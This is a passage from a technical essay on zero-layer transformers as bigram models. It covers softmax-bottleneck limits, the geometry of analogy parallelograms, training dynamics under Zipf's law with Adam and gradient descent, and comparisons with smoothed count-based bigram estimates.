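With V equally spaced unembeddings and an embedding of length α, the circle construction of Godey and Artzi gives the most likely successor a logit that exceeds those of its neighbours on the circle by

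α (1 − cos(2π/V)) ≈ 2π² α / V²

The α needed for a given margin therefore grows as V². For a margin of one nat with GPT-2's vocabulary, α is so large that 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are spaced 8 apart, so rounding would erase the margin. Two coordinates are enough in principle, but using them this way is practical only for a small vocabulary.

In *Bigram 1*, Liu trained models on a similar problem, in which the tokens are 10 points on a ring and a walker moves from each point to a neighbouring one. When the walker always moved right, each token had only one successor, and a model of width two reached zero loss. When the walker moved left or right with equal probability, the best possible perplexity was 2, but a model of width two only reached about 3. A model of width four reached 2, even with 1,000 points. Liu's model had tied weights and one attention layer. With a single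 token to read, that layer acts as a fixed matrix between the embedding and the unembedding, so the rank of the logit table still cannot exceed the width.

Two coordinates are too few here because two tokens can share the highest value in a row, with all others far below, only if their unembeddings are adjacent corners of the polygon that encloses all the unembeddings. The walk therefore requires a side between the left and right neighbours of every point. A polygon's sides form a single loop, but on a ring of 10 the required sides would form two separate loops, one through the even points and one through the odd points.

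On a ring with an odd number of points, steps of two visit every point in one loop, and a width of two is enough for a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. With five points, one can place the unembeddings around a pentagon in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 and point each embedding directly away from the same token's unembedding. The embedding of 0 then points at the side between the unembeddings of 4 and 1, its two neighbours on the ring.

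### Several likely successors

With more coordinates, the arrangement no longer has to suit the particular pairs. Give each token y its own angle θ_y and the 2m coordinates

u_y = (cos θ_y, sin θ_y, cos 2θ_y, sin 2θ_y, …, cos mθ_y, sin mθ_y)

Each row of logits is now a sum of waves with at most m cycles around the circle, and the embedding sets the size of each wave. For any m successors s, there is a sum of this kind (up to a row shift) that is zero at the successors and negative at every other token:

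−R Π_s (1 − cos(θ − θ_s))

Adding a second sum of waves that passes through the successors' log-probabilities gives the successors the right relative probabilities. As R grows, the total probability of all other tokens goes to zero. A zero-layer transformer of width 2m can therefore get arbitrarily close to the loss floor on any corpus in which no token has more than m different successors, however large the vocabulary.

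*R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* gives a matching result for search systems that compare a query vector with item vectors. The number of dimensions needed to make every set of up to k items retrievable grows in proportion to k, but not with the total number of items.

No arrangement of unembeddings in a model of width d can rank every set of up to d/2 + 1 successors above all other tokens. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions they enclose) overlap. The logit at a point in the overlap is a weighted average of the first group's logits and also of the second group's, so the lowest logit in one group cannot exceed the highest in the other. The smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 tokens, or 385 for a width of 768, and they can never all rank above the other group's.

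Real text does not meet the condition on successors. Barkeshli and colleagues counted 130 million different bigrams with GPT-2's vocabulary, or about 2,600 successors for the average token. The weights are also impractical, since R may have to be as large as 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for a margin of one nat, even with m = 2. The retrieval paper shows that a fixed margin between unit vectors is possible with a number of dimensions on the order of k² times the logarithm of the number of items.

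Basri and Jacobs's bounds for the m most likely tokens apply even to random unembeddings, and experiments on random and trained matrices support them. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a blog post on a related toy problem, describes the idea behind the proof. The idea is to choose, among the vectors that give the m chosen tokens equal logits, the one in the span of their unembeddings. With high probability, every other token then has a lower logit, and lengthening the vector widens the gap.

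A rough calculation suggests that a zero-layer transformer with random unembeddings, a width of 768 and GPT-2's vocabulary could choose the 33 most likely successors of a typical token, in any proportions, but would order the remaining 50,224 randomly. If the m chosen tokens have a logit of 1, the other logits are approximately normally distributed around zero with variance m/(d − m), where d is the width. The largest of V such logits is about √(2 log V) standard deviations above zero, which is 4.65 for GPT-2's vocabulary size. At a width of 768, this largest logit stays below 1 for m up to about 33.

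The blog post also shows what errors can look like when a model reaches its limit, using a small network with one hidden layer trained to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens. The network learned a binary code for each token. Its final vector marked every coordinate used by the code of any token in the set, and a token's logit depended on how much of its code was marked. Occasionally the marked coordinates also covered the whole code of an unrelated token, which then received as much probability as the tokens in the set. A Bloom filter (a compact data structure for testing set membership) makes mistakes in the same way.

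A zero-layer transformer could store such final vectors directly as embeddings, since it needs only one per current token. With 30 successors, a width of 768 and codes that use 18 coordinates each, about one unrelated token in 200,000 would be covered by accident. With a vocabulary of 50,257, more than one row in five would contain at least one such token. There is no evidence that trained language models use these codes.

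Basri and Jacobs conclude that their results cast doubt on whether the softmax bottleneck significantly limits large language models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites their paper, among others, for the view that the bottleneck partly limits expressivity in practice. The two views are compatible because a model can assign accurate probabilities to its top tokens and still be wrong about particular combinations.

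### King, queen, man and woman

The earlier constraints from dependent unembeddings become easy to see when four related words form a parallelogram:

u_king + u_woman = u_queen + u_man

Taking the dot product with any embedding and exponentiating gives

Q(king|x) Q(woman|x) = Q(queen|x) Q(man|x)

after every current token x. Arrange the four words in a two-by-two table, with rank (royal or common) on one side and gender on the other. The equation is the condition for rank and gender to be statistically independent. The model can choose how likely the next word is to be royal, and how likely it is to be female, but it cannot make one depend on the other.

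Suppose that only these four words ever follow x, and that the embedding can set the two probabilities freely. The best fit is then the product of the true probabilities for rank and gender, and the extra loss is the mutual information between the two:

| True probabilities of king, queen, man, woman | Best fit | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.693 |
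| 0.7, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.611 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.193 |

The model handles rows where x is followed by a single word or by two words on the same side of the parallelogram, but it fails when the two words are diagonally opposite. In the row with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, "woman" follows x 30% of the time and "queen" never does, yet the model ranks "queen" higher.

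Chang and McCallum (2022) prove a general version in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. If the unembeddings of several words are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin, then for some subsets of those words, no vector gives every word in the subset a positive logit that is higher than the logits of the remaining words. The theorem applies to any model with this output layer, so a wider model has the same problem if the unembeddings of the four words still form a parallelogram.

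Real parallelograms are only approximate. If the two sums of unembeddings differ by a small vector ε, then

log [Q(king|x) Q(woman|x) / (Q(queen|x) Q(man|x))] = ε · e_x

In Chang and McCallum's example, ε has length 0.01 and the final vector has length at most 20. The right-hand side is then at most 0.2, so the first product can exceed the second by at most 22%. Giving "king" and "woman" probabilities of 49% each and the other two words 1% each would require a right-hand side of 7.8, so ε would have to be at least 39 times as long.

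How often such parallelograms occur is a matter of dispute. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, define a linear analogy as one in which adding the same vector turns the first word of each pair into the second, which gives a parallelogram if it holds exactly. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) cites several studies that question whether word vectors really have this shape, and treats analogies as parallel lines of possibly different lengths. That weaker condition still causes trouble here. If u_king − u_man is c times u_queen − u_woman, for some positive c, then

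Q(king|x) / Q(man|x) = [Q(queen|x) / Q(woman|x)]^c

The four points still lie in a plane and their diagonals still cross, so "king" and "woman" can never both rank above both "queen" and "man".

A zero-layer transformer learns its unembeddings, so those of "king", "man", "queen" and "woman" need not form a parallelogram. An exact parallelogram would not increase the loss if P(king|x)/P(man|x) equalled P(queen|x)/P(woman|x) after every token x. When the two ratios are close after most tokens, a narrow model can save dimensions by treating them as equal, which causes errors after the tokens where they differ.

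Chang and McCallum tested the diagonals in GPT-2 Small. They took sets of four words from a standard collection of analogies and inserted two of the four into sentence templates in which either could come last, such as one that mentions Paris and Germany and ends by choosing a favourite. They trained on some word pairs and tested on others, with the unembeddings frozen. The table gives the test perplexity for an ordinary softmax and for a mixture of three:

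| Relation | Diagonal, softmax | Diagonal, mixture | Side, softmax | Side, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Capitals of the world | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| City in state | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

For the three geographic relations, the mixture helps much more on diagonals than on sides, as the theorem predicts. In the Paris example, a single softmax gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893 and ranked "France" above "Germany". However, the mixture hardly helps with family words, the category of the paper's king and queen example. Freezing the unembeddings also prevented the models from breaking up a parallelogram, whereas a zero-layer transformer can do so during training.

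The effect on ordinary text is small. On web text, a mixture of three softmaxes lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 Small from 18.72 to 18.63, a reduction in loss of about 0.005 nats. Chang and McCallum's own variant, which also uses earlier positions and layers, lowered it to 18.29. That variant's gains were three to five times larger in the most ambiguous 5–10% of contexts.

### Probability on the wrong tokens

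Because the probabilities in each row sum to one, underestimating some successors means overestimating others. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, derive a limit on the overestimates. Suppose that no log-probability in a row is more than δ too low, so that Q(y|x) ≥ exp(−δ) P(y|x) for every y. All tokens other than y then have a total probability of at least exp(−δ) (1 − P(y|x)), which leaves

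Q(y|x) ≤ P(y|x) + 1 − exp(−δ)

If δ is 0.1, an absent pair can have a probability of at most 0.095. The bound explains why it works to generate text only from tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold, a common practice called truncation sampling. A threshold of 1 − exp(−δ) removes every token that should have zero probability.

The safe threshold can also remove the correct words. In the row with true probabilities 0.7 for "king" and 0.3 for "woman", the best fit gives "woman" only 0.09, so δ is log(0.3/0.09) = 1.204 and the safe threshold is 0.7. All four words fall below it and are removed. A lower threshold would not fix this, because any threshold that removes "queen", at 0.21, also removes "woman".

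Finlayson and colleagues therefore use the unembeddings to decide which tokens are genuine. As in the theorem of Ganea and colleagues, the best embedding for a row gives the model and the corpus the same average unembedding:

Σ_y Q(y|x) u_y = Σ_y P(y|x) u_y

If every distribution that satisfies this equation gives y a positive probability, then y must really follow x. In the example, the candidates are the distributions in which "king" or "queen" comes next with probability 0.7, and "king" or "man" comes next with probability 0.7. They can all be written as

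(0.49 + t, 0.21 − t, 0.21 − t, 0.09 + t)

with t between −0.09 and 0.21. "King" has a probability of at least 0.40 in all of them, so it is certainly a successor. "Queen" and "man" have zero probability at one end of the range, and "woman" has zero probability at the other. The model's output cannot settle which of these words really follow x.

These theorems apply to any softmax model whose final vector minimises the loss. It is less clear whether the bottleneck is the main cause of unlikely tokens in text from large models, and Finlayson and colleagues expect many causes. They combined their test with a threshold and applied it to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. After "Taylor", the combined method rejected some implausible tokens while keeping plausible ones that the model had given lower probability. In pilot studies, it did better than threshold methods at open-ended generation when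 the methods were set to keep few tokens. A zero-layer transformer doesn't need the test, because counting the corpus bigrams directly identifies the absent pairs.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for the enclosed tokens that *Stolen Probability* describes. They used linear programming to check whether any final vector would give a token a higher logit than all the others. Before that, they tried a faster search that starts from the token's own unembedding and adjusts the vector whenever another token has the highest logit.

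Thirteen of the 143 translation models had tokens that could never rank first, and all 13 came from one family with a width of 512. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had such a token. Nearly all of the affected tokens were single characters or fragments of garbled text. Only two were word stems, including "erecti", which was left over from rare or misspelled medical words. In the models overall, rare tokens also took the most search steps to confirm that they could rank first.

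Random vectors show why the problem nearly disappears at realistic widths. If the unembeddings are random vectors of length one and the embedding equals u_y, the logit of y is 1. The other logits have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, and with V tokens the largest of them is about √(2 log V / d). With 10,000 tokens, this is below 1 for a given y at widths above about 18, so y has the largest logit. For that to hold for every y at once, the width must be above about 37. Grivas and colleagues found that in a random output layer of that size, every token should be able to have the largest logit beyond a width of 30. They also report that the effect in *Stolen Probability*, which studied small recurrent models, began to fade at a width of 200.

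Even if a model can rank any token first, it may not be able to produce every ranking of the tokens. In two dimensions, the ranking changes only when the embedding turns past a direction perpendicular to the line between two unembeddings. A full turn passes two such directions for each pair of tokens, so a model with V tokens can produce at most V(V − 1) rankings. That is at most 12 of the 24 rankings of four tokens, and at most 90 of the more than 3.6 million rankings of ten.

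In a zero-layer transformer, a token needs to rank first only if it is the most common successor of some other token, and many rare tokens never are. The rare tokens at risk of being misranked are those that should rank first after exactly one token, such as the second half of an unusual name.

### Rare tokens and irregular pairs

The rows of rare current tokens contribute little to the loss. If the frequencies in GPT-2's vocabulary followed Zipf's law, the 100 most common tokens would account for about 45% of all positions and the rarer half of the vocabulary for about 6%. But each token has its own embedding e_x, which training can fit to that token's row alone, however rare the token is. All rows share the same unembeddings, whose arrangement depends mostly on the common rows.

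The model can therefore predict well after a rare token that has a single dominant successor, or whose successors resemble those of a common token. It fails when a rare token's row depends on a distinction that the rows of common tokens do not. In the earlier corpus of 152,420 bigrams, for example, the best width-one model with an output bias drops the rare pattern and so gives the pair "r1 r2" five times its true probability.

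Common words also form irregular pairs. English speakers say "strong tea" but rarely "powerful tea", although the two adjectives precede many of the same nouns. A model that learns mainly from the shared pattern will underestimate the probability of "tea" after "strong" and overestimate it after "powerful".

Whether it is worth correcting such a pair depends on how much the correction disturbs other predictions. Suppose that the shared pattern makes the logit of y after x too low by s, and that the unembeddings have length one and point in random directions. Adding t u_y to e_x raises the logit of y by t. It also changes the logit of every other token by a random amount with variance t²/d, which by the small-error formula costs about t²/(2d) in that row. If p = P(y|x) is small, the best correction satisfies

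t = d p (1 − exp(t − s))

For a width of 768 and an error of 3 nats, the model would correct 2.59 nats if p is 0.01, 0.69 if p is 0.001, and 0.07 if p is 0.0001. P(x) does not appear in the equation because the benefit and the harm both fall in the same row.

The model can also correct the pair by changing u_y, but this affects the logit of y after other tokens too. Likewise, the change is worthwhile if x accounts for a large enough share of the tokens that precede y. "Hague" makes up a tiny fraction of the tokens that follow "the", but "the" usually precedes "Hague", so the model can store the pair in the unembedding of "Hague".

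The pairs a narrow model is most likely to get wrong are irregular ones in which each token makes up less than about 1/d of the other's neighbours, where d is the model's width. At a width of 768, that is about 0.13%. Most of these pairs combine fairly common words that each have many partners. The true threshold may well be lower, because trained vectors are not random and similar irregular pairs can share a direction.

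Hutchinson, Ostendorf and Fazel built the distinction between regular and irregular pairs into their language models in the early 2010s. Their sparse plus low-rank models add a second table to the low-rank one:

L[x,y] = u_y · e_x + S[x,y]

S is zero almost everywhere, and its few other entries hold exceptions such as set phrases. A single entry would repair the "king" and "woman" row. The low-rank part could make "king" nearly certain, and a large entry for "woman" would then raise its probability to 0.3 without affecting "queen" or "man". At GPT-2's vocabulary size, one more unit of width adds 100,514 parameters, enough to hold about 100,000 separate exceptions in S (not counting the storage for their positions). A zero-layer transformer has no equivalent of S, so it has to represent exceptions with the same d coordinates as everything else.

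These claims are inferred from geometry and from deeper models, because direct measurements are missing. Liu, who experimented with artificial low-rank bigrams, listed which tokens incur the largest loss as an open question in January 2026, and nobody appears to have answered it since. The raw loss of each token would be misleading, because a token with many plausible successors has a high loss even in a perfect model. Each row's contribution to the excess loss would be more useful, and it would be easy to compute for Liu's artificial data.

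## How does training fill in the table?

A zero-layer transformer starts with small random vectors, so its logits are all close to zero and every next token has a probability of about 1/V. Training then moves the logit table towards the log bigram probabilities, as far as the width allows. The model learns some parts of the table thousands of steps before others, and most of this order follows from the gradient of the loss.

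### The gradient and the two factors

Row x of the table contributes

P(x) · (log Z_x − Σ_y P(y|x) L[x,y])

to the loss, where Z_x is the sum of the exponentials in the row. Raising L[x,y] by a tiny amount raises log Z_x by Q(y|x) times that amount, and the sum over next tokens by P(y|x) times that amount. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is therefore the slope given earlier,

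G[x,y] = P(x) (Q(y|x) − P(y|x))

Gradient descent on a full-width table subtracts η G[x,y] from each logit, where η is the learning rate. In the twelve-bigram text, "the" is the current token in a third of the bigrams. With all logits at zero, the row of G for "the" is 1/12 for each article, −1/6 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The first step therefore lowers the logits for the articles and raises the logit for "cat". The logit for "dog" doesn't change because its initial probability of one quarter is already correct.

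A zero-layer transformer does not store its logits, so training has to change them through W_E and W_U. Because L[x,y] = u_y · e_x, the chain rule gives

gradient for e_x = Σ_y G[x,y] u_y

gradient for u_y = Σ_x G[x,y] e_x

Each embedding moves towards the unembeddings of tokens that the model underestimates after x, and away from those that it overestimates. To first order in η, one step changes a logit by

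ΔL[x,y] ≈ −η ( Σ_z G[x,z] (u_z · u_y) + Σ_w G[w,y] (e_w · e_x) )

In a full-width table, only G[x,y] affects this logit. In the low-rank model, errors on other pairs affect it too, in proportion to how similar their vectors are to those of x and y. If the model underestimates "cat" after "the", the training step also raises the logits of words whose unembeddings resemble that of "cat", and it raises the logit of "cat" after tokens whose embeddings resemble that of "the".

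### The first steps

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived closed forms for the weights early in training. Their transformer has attention layers, but it represents tokens as one-hot vectors and has a V by V output matrix, W_O. Its direct path is therefore a full-width logit table. If all weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent leaves the attention layers at zero and sets the entry of W_O for x and y to

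η (P(x) P(y|x) − P(x)/V)

After s steps, W_O is close to s times the table −η G[x,y], computed with Q(y|x) = 1/V. The error is of order s²η². The weights inside the attention layers are much smaller, of order η² or η⁴. So early in training, the whole transformer behaves almost like a zero-layer transformer of full width.

The closed form contains joint probabilities instead of the logarithms found in the best table. Early in training, a pair that is 100 times rarer than another has a logit about 100 times closer to zero (ignoring the small term P(x)/V). The logits approach their logarithmic values later, as each Q(y|x) approaches P(y|x) and the logit stops changing.

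Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer attention-only model and TinyStories text restricted to the 3,000 most frequent words. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between W_O and its predicted value stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). With a learning rate ten times larger, every weight matrix still had a similarity above 0.7 after 100 epochs, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Removing the predicted component from W_O at that point raised the loss to 8.29, slightly worse than a uniform guess. But a few very common pairs dominate a table of joint probabilities, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that the entries for rare pairs are accurate.

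### Strong directions before weak ones

A full-width table starts to move in every direction at once, but a factored table does not, because the gradient for each of its two matrices is proportional to the vectors in the other. If both matrices were exactly zero, neither would ever change. They grow exponentially when they start from small random values.

To see how fast, take the singular value decomposition of −G at the start of training. Let σ_k be its kth singular value, and let a_k and b_k be the components of W_E and W_U along the matching patterns over current and next tokens. While the logits are small, G hardly changes, and

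da_k/dt = σ_k b_k

db_k/dt = σ_k a_k

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Both components soon grow as exp(σ_k t), so the corresponding part of the logit table grows as exp(2σ_k t). Suppose two parts start at a size of 0.0001, and one has twice the singular value of the other. When the stronger part reaches 1, the weaker one has only reached 0.01. In a full-width table that started at zero, the weaker part would already be half as large as the stronger.

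This pattern is well known from simpler factorisation problems with squared error. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, when the factors start small, the part of their product that fits the top k singular components develops on a faster time scale than the rest. *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2023) reports experiments in which the singular values changed one at a time, each staying near its initial value until the previous one had reached its target. With cross-entropy, the separation is less clean because the singular directions of G change as the predictions improve.

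### Token frequencies before pairs

With uniform predictions, −G splits into a part for token frequencies and a part for pairs:

−G[x,y] = P(x) (P(y) − 1/V) + (P(x,y) − P(x) P(y))

The frequency part of the gradient has rank one. Every row pushes the unembeddings in the same direction, so the contributions of all current tokens add up. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, the singular value of this part is 0.0126 for GPT-2's vocabulary. To produce an equally strong direction, a single pair's share of all bigrams would have to be 1.26 percentage points higher than if successive tokens were independent. Once the model has learned the frequencies, Q(y|x) = P(y), and only the pair-specific part of the gradient remains.

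An output bias learns the frequencies even sooner, because its gradient for y is the sum of G[x,y] over all x, which does not shrink when the vectors are small.

In some texts, a model learns another pattern before the word frequencies. In the twelve-bigram text, the singular values of −G at the start of training are 0.285, 0.118 and 0.049. The largest corresponds to the alternation between articles and nouns, and the second to the higher frequency of "the" and "cat". A model would learn the alternation first because the four word frequencies are so similar.

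After the model learns the token frequencies, the strongest directions of P(x,y) − P(x)P(y) grow fastest, and these depend mostly on common pairs. In the invented corpus of 152,420 bigrams, the common pattern has a singular value 5,625 times that of the rare one. A width-one model with an output bias would therefore first learn the common pattern, which also lowers the loss more than the rare one does.

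Language models go through a similar sequence during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including models with two non-transformer architectures. The models' log-probabilities at first correlated most strongly with word frequencies, then with bigram probabilities, and then with the probabilities of longer sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell.

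Liu suggests that a model can also get stuck in the frequency stage. Other researchers had found that the loss of transformers trained without warmup (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start) tended to plateau at about 7.5. That is close to 7.57 nats, the entropy of the frequencies of 50,304 tokens that follow Zipf's law. Liu hypothesizes that large early steps fit the frequencies too aggressively and delay everything else.

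### Zipf's law and rare rows

Zipf's law also makes training slow. Real text comes close to the law's 1/k frequencies. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) fitted frequencies proportional to 1/k^α and found α = 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

Because G contains the factor P(x), the rows of rare tokens learn slowly. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, the same error in Q moves the row of the 10,000th most common token 10,000 times more slowly than the row of the most common one. These rare rows still matter, because in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, those outside the top 1,000 account for 32% of all positions.

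Kunstner and Bach worked out the consequences for the squared-error bigram model described earlier, whose V by V table holds probabilities. They assume that both the token frequencies and the sorted successor probabilities in each row follow Zipf's law. With their step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies every error in the row of the kth token by 1 − 1/k. That row therefore needs on the order of k steps. To reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as

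V^(1−ε)

which is almost proportional to V when ε is small. Summing their series for V = 32,000 gives about 38 steps to halve the excess loss, 3,750 to reduce it to a tenth and 23,000 to reduce it to a hundredth.

Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every entry moves by the same amount however rare its row is. Kunstner and Bach use it as a simplified stand-in for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. The number of steps sign descent needs is proportional to √V. By their formula, at V = 32,000, about 210 steps are enough to reach a tenth of the initial excess, and about 690 to reach a hundredth.

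Sign descent has this advantage only under certain conditions. Its step size must suit the planned length of training, because with a fixed step size it ends up oscillating around the solution. The number of steps it needs grows more slowly with V than gradient descent's only if the goal is to remove more than half of the excess. If the frequencies fell faster than 1/k, the number of steps for gradient descent would not grow with V, while sign descent would still need about √V steps.

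Kunstner and Bach also ran gradient descent and sign descent on real bigrams from OpenWebText with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The loss curves were close to the predictions, though not identical. When they varied the vocabulary size V, the number of steps grew as V^(1−ε) for gradient descent and as √V for sign descent, after they fitted one constant for each curve.

In Kunstner and Bach's model, every entry of the table changes independently, and its target is a probability. In a narrow softmax model, the entries share vectors and the targets are logarithms, which are minus infinity for absent pairs. Kunstner and Bach list cross-entropy and models with two trainable factors as open problems, because their method needs an exact formula for the model's state after each step.

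Enoch and Dohmatob add a limited width to the squared-error model. They give each current token a fixed random embedding and train only the output matrix until it is optimal, so all the remaining excess loss is due to the width. For exact Zipf frequencies, GPT-2's vocabulary and a width of 768, their equation predicts that about 52% of the initial excess remains, mostly in the rows of less common tokens. Their measurements on WikiText-2 and OpenWebText closely matched the theory. A model that learns its embeddings should do considerably better, because it can give similar vectors to tokens with similar successors.

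### Cross-entropy and Adam

For a full-width table of logits trained with cross-entropy, the number of steps also depends on how many successors each token has. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, generated pairs of tokens from random grammars with an adjustable number of likely successors. They estimate how the number of steps grows with V:

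| Type of text | Adam | Plain gradient descent on random batches |
|---|---|---|
| A few likely successors per token | √V | V |
| Many likely successors per token | V | V² |

In the text with few successors, each token is the current token in only about 1/V of the samples. The average gradient for a logit in its row is proportional to 1/V, and the random variation between batches is proportional to 1/√V. Adam's steps are proportional to the ratio of the two, 1/√V, so the logit needs about √V steps to reach its target. Adam's advantage does not depend on Zipf's law, which is not assumed here. One-layer transformers trained with Adam on vocabularies of 32 to 256 tokens followed both predicted rates.

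Adam is fast, but it can underestimate the probability of rare tokens. A rare token's logit gets a small push downwards in the many batches where the token does not occur as a next token, and a large push upwards in the few where it does. Gradient descent adds up these pushes, and they balance when the predicted probability is right. Adam divides each push by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This estimate is largest just after the token has occurred, so Adam shrinks the upward pushes most. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that, for a simplified version of Adam, the pushes then balance at a probability below the true frequency, and a smaller learning rate does not correct this.

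Kar tested this on artificial bigram text with a network of width 64 that reads only the current token, so it is a bigram model, like a zero-layer transformer. Training with gradient descent and momentum (which averages recent gradients) ended with a KL divergence of 0.094 nats from the true probabilities. With Adam, the divergence was 0.228 nats, or 0.159 when the running estimate covered more steps. The width is probably not the cause, since 16 coordinates and an output bias are enough to represent this table. Overfitting may be a cause, because training went through the same 520,000 pairs about ten times. Kar did not measure how much of the difference came from rare tokens.

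### High-rank gradients and low-rank updates

At each step, a narrow model can follow only part of G. Godey and Artzi prove that the gradient with respect to the logits typically has nearly full rank, whereas one update can change the logit table only by a table of rank at most 2d, because the logit tables before and after the step each have rank at most d. For GPT-2's smallest width, 2d is 1,536, out of a possible rank of 50,257.

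The proof counts the tokens that appear as the only observed successor of some context. With long contexts, most of which occur once, nearly every token qualifies. In a bigram table, common tokens have thousands of successors, so fewer tokens qualify and the proof guarantees a lower minimum rank, although the actual rank may still be close to V.

They then measured how much of the gradient reaches the layers below the output matrix in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. The part that the matrix cancels has between 95% and 99% of the gradient's norm. The remaining part is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem it has between 14% and 31% of the norm, in line with the measured cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3. A random subspace of d dimensions would preserve about √(d/V) of the norm, or 12% for the smallest GPT-2. The output matrices thus seem to do little to preserve the most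 important directions, even though fewer than 1,000 components can express 70% of the gradient in Pythia-1B.

The 95–99% figure is less of a problem for a zero-layer transformer than it suggests. The cancelled part of the gradient consists of changes to the logits that no change in e_x could produce with the current unembeddings. If every e_x is already optimal for those unembeddings, Σ_y G[x,y] u_y is zero and W_U cancels the whole gradient without harming training. W_U also receives its own gradient, which does not pass through W_U. But in a deep transformer, all the layers below the output matrix depend on the part of the gradient that gets through.

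Godey and Artzi tested how the rank of the output matrix affects training by training eight transformers with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. All had the same layers and an internal width of 4,096, but each model's output matrix was a product of two factors that limited its rank to a different value, from 32 to 4,096. Higher ranks gave lower losses throughout. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training data, to match the final loss of the model with rank 32. However, a lower rank also restricts which predictions a model can make, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in loss comes from slower learning and how much from a higher minimum loss.

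A second experiment avoids that problem with an artificial language in which each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. This is a bigram rule because every token is followed by itself, and a width of two is enough to express it for any V. Godey and Artzi trained transformers of width 576 with 106 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. The models learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small. As V grew towards 131,072, training became more sensitive to the learning rate, until the models failed to converge properly at any rate tested.

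The repetition rule is an especially hard case for low-rank updates. At the start of training, −G for the bigram table has V − 1 singular values of 1/V, so no direction stands out. At the largest vocabulary, even the best update of rank 2d = 1,152 would capture only 9% of the gradient's norm. For ordinary text, the singular values are much less even.

The larger vocabularies also provided less training per symbol. At V = 131,072, each symbol occurred about 300 times, as Godey and Artzi point out, but in only about five of the 640,000 training sequences of 64 tokens, compared with 625 sequences at V = 1,024. The failure could therefore reflect too few updates for each symbol as well as the compression of the gradient. The models were also full transformers, which could in principle learn a general rule for copying the current token, whereas a zero-layer transformer would have to learn the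 repetition separately for every symbol, by aligning that symbol's embedding with its unembedding.

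## How does it compare with a bigram model made by counting?

Counting avoids the slow training of rows for rare tokens. One pass through the corpus gives the frequency of every pair, with no learning rate to choose. The resulting table reaches the minimum loss H, so no zero-layer transformer can have a lower loss on the training text. On new text, either model can have the lower loss, depending mostly on the probabilities each assigns to pairs that don't appear in the training text.

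### Raw counts on new text

Let c(x,y) be the number of times y follows x in the training text, and c(x) the number of bigrams that begin with x. The raw estimate is

P_raw(y|x) = c(x,y) / c(x)

A single pair with a count of zero makes the loss infinite on any new text that contains it, as with "andrejq". Such pairs are common even when the corpus is large. In *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) counted pairs in 366 million words of English, with a vocabulary of 260,741. Of the 68 billion possible pairs, 14.5 million occurred, 8.0 million of them only once.

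The Good–Turing estimate of the share of unseen pairs in a new text is the number of pairs that occurred once divided by the total number of pairs counted, which here is 2.2%. If unseen pairs occur independently at that rate, only about one in nine 100-word passages contains none of them. The raw model has infinite loss on the rest.

Pairs that did occur cause a milder problem. A pair that occurred once in the training text probably did so by chance, so its raw frequency is usually too high an estimate of its probability (Goodman, 2001, *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*). Smoothing corrects both errors.

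### Three ways to smooth

Add-λ smoothing pretends that every pair occurred λ more times than it did:

P(y|x) = (c(x,y) + λ) / (c(x) + λV)

Karpathy's correction for "jq" used λ = 1. That works for 27 tokens but distorts the estimates for a large vocabulary. With V = 50,257, a token that occurs 1,000 times would get 98% of its row from the added counts. A smaller λ reduces this distortion, but every unseen successor of x still gets the same probability. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1996) gives the example of "burnish the" and "burnish thou". If neither occurs in the corpus, both get the same probability, although "the" is far more common than "thou". Additive smoothing performed poorly in the paper's tests.

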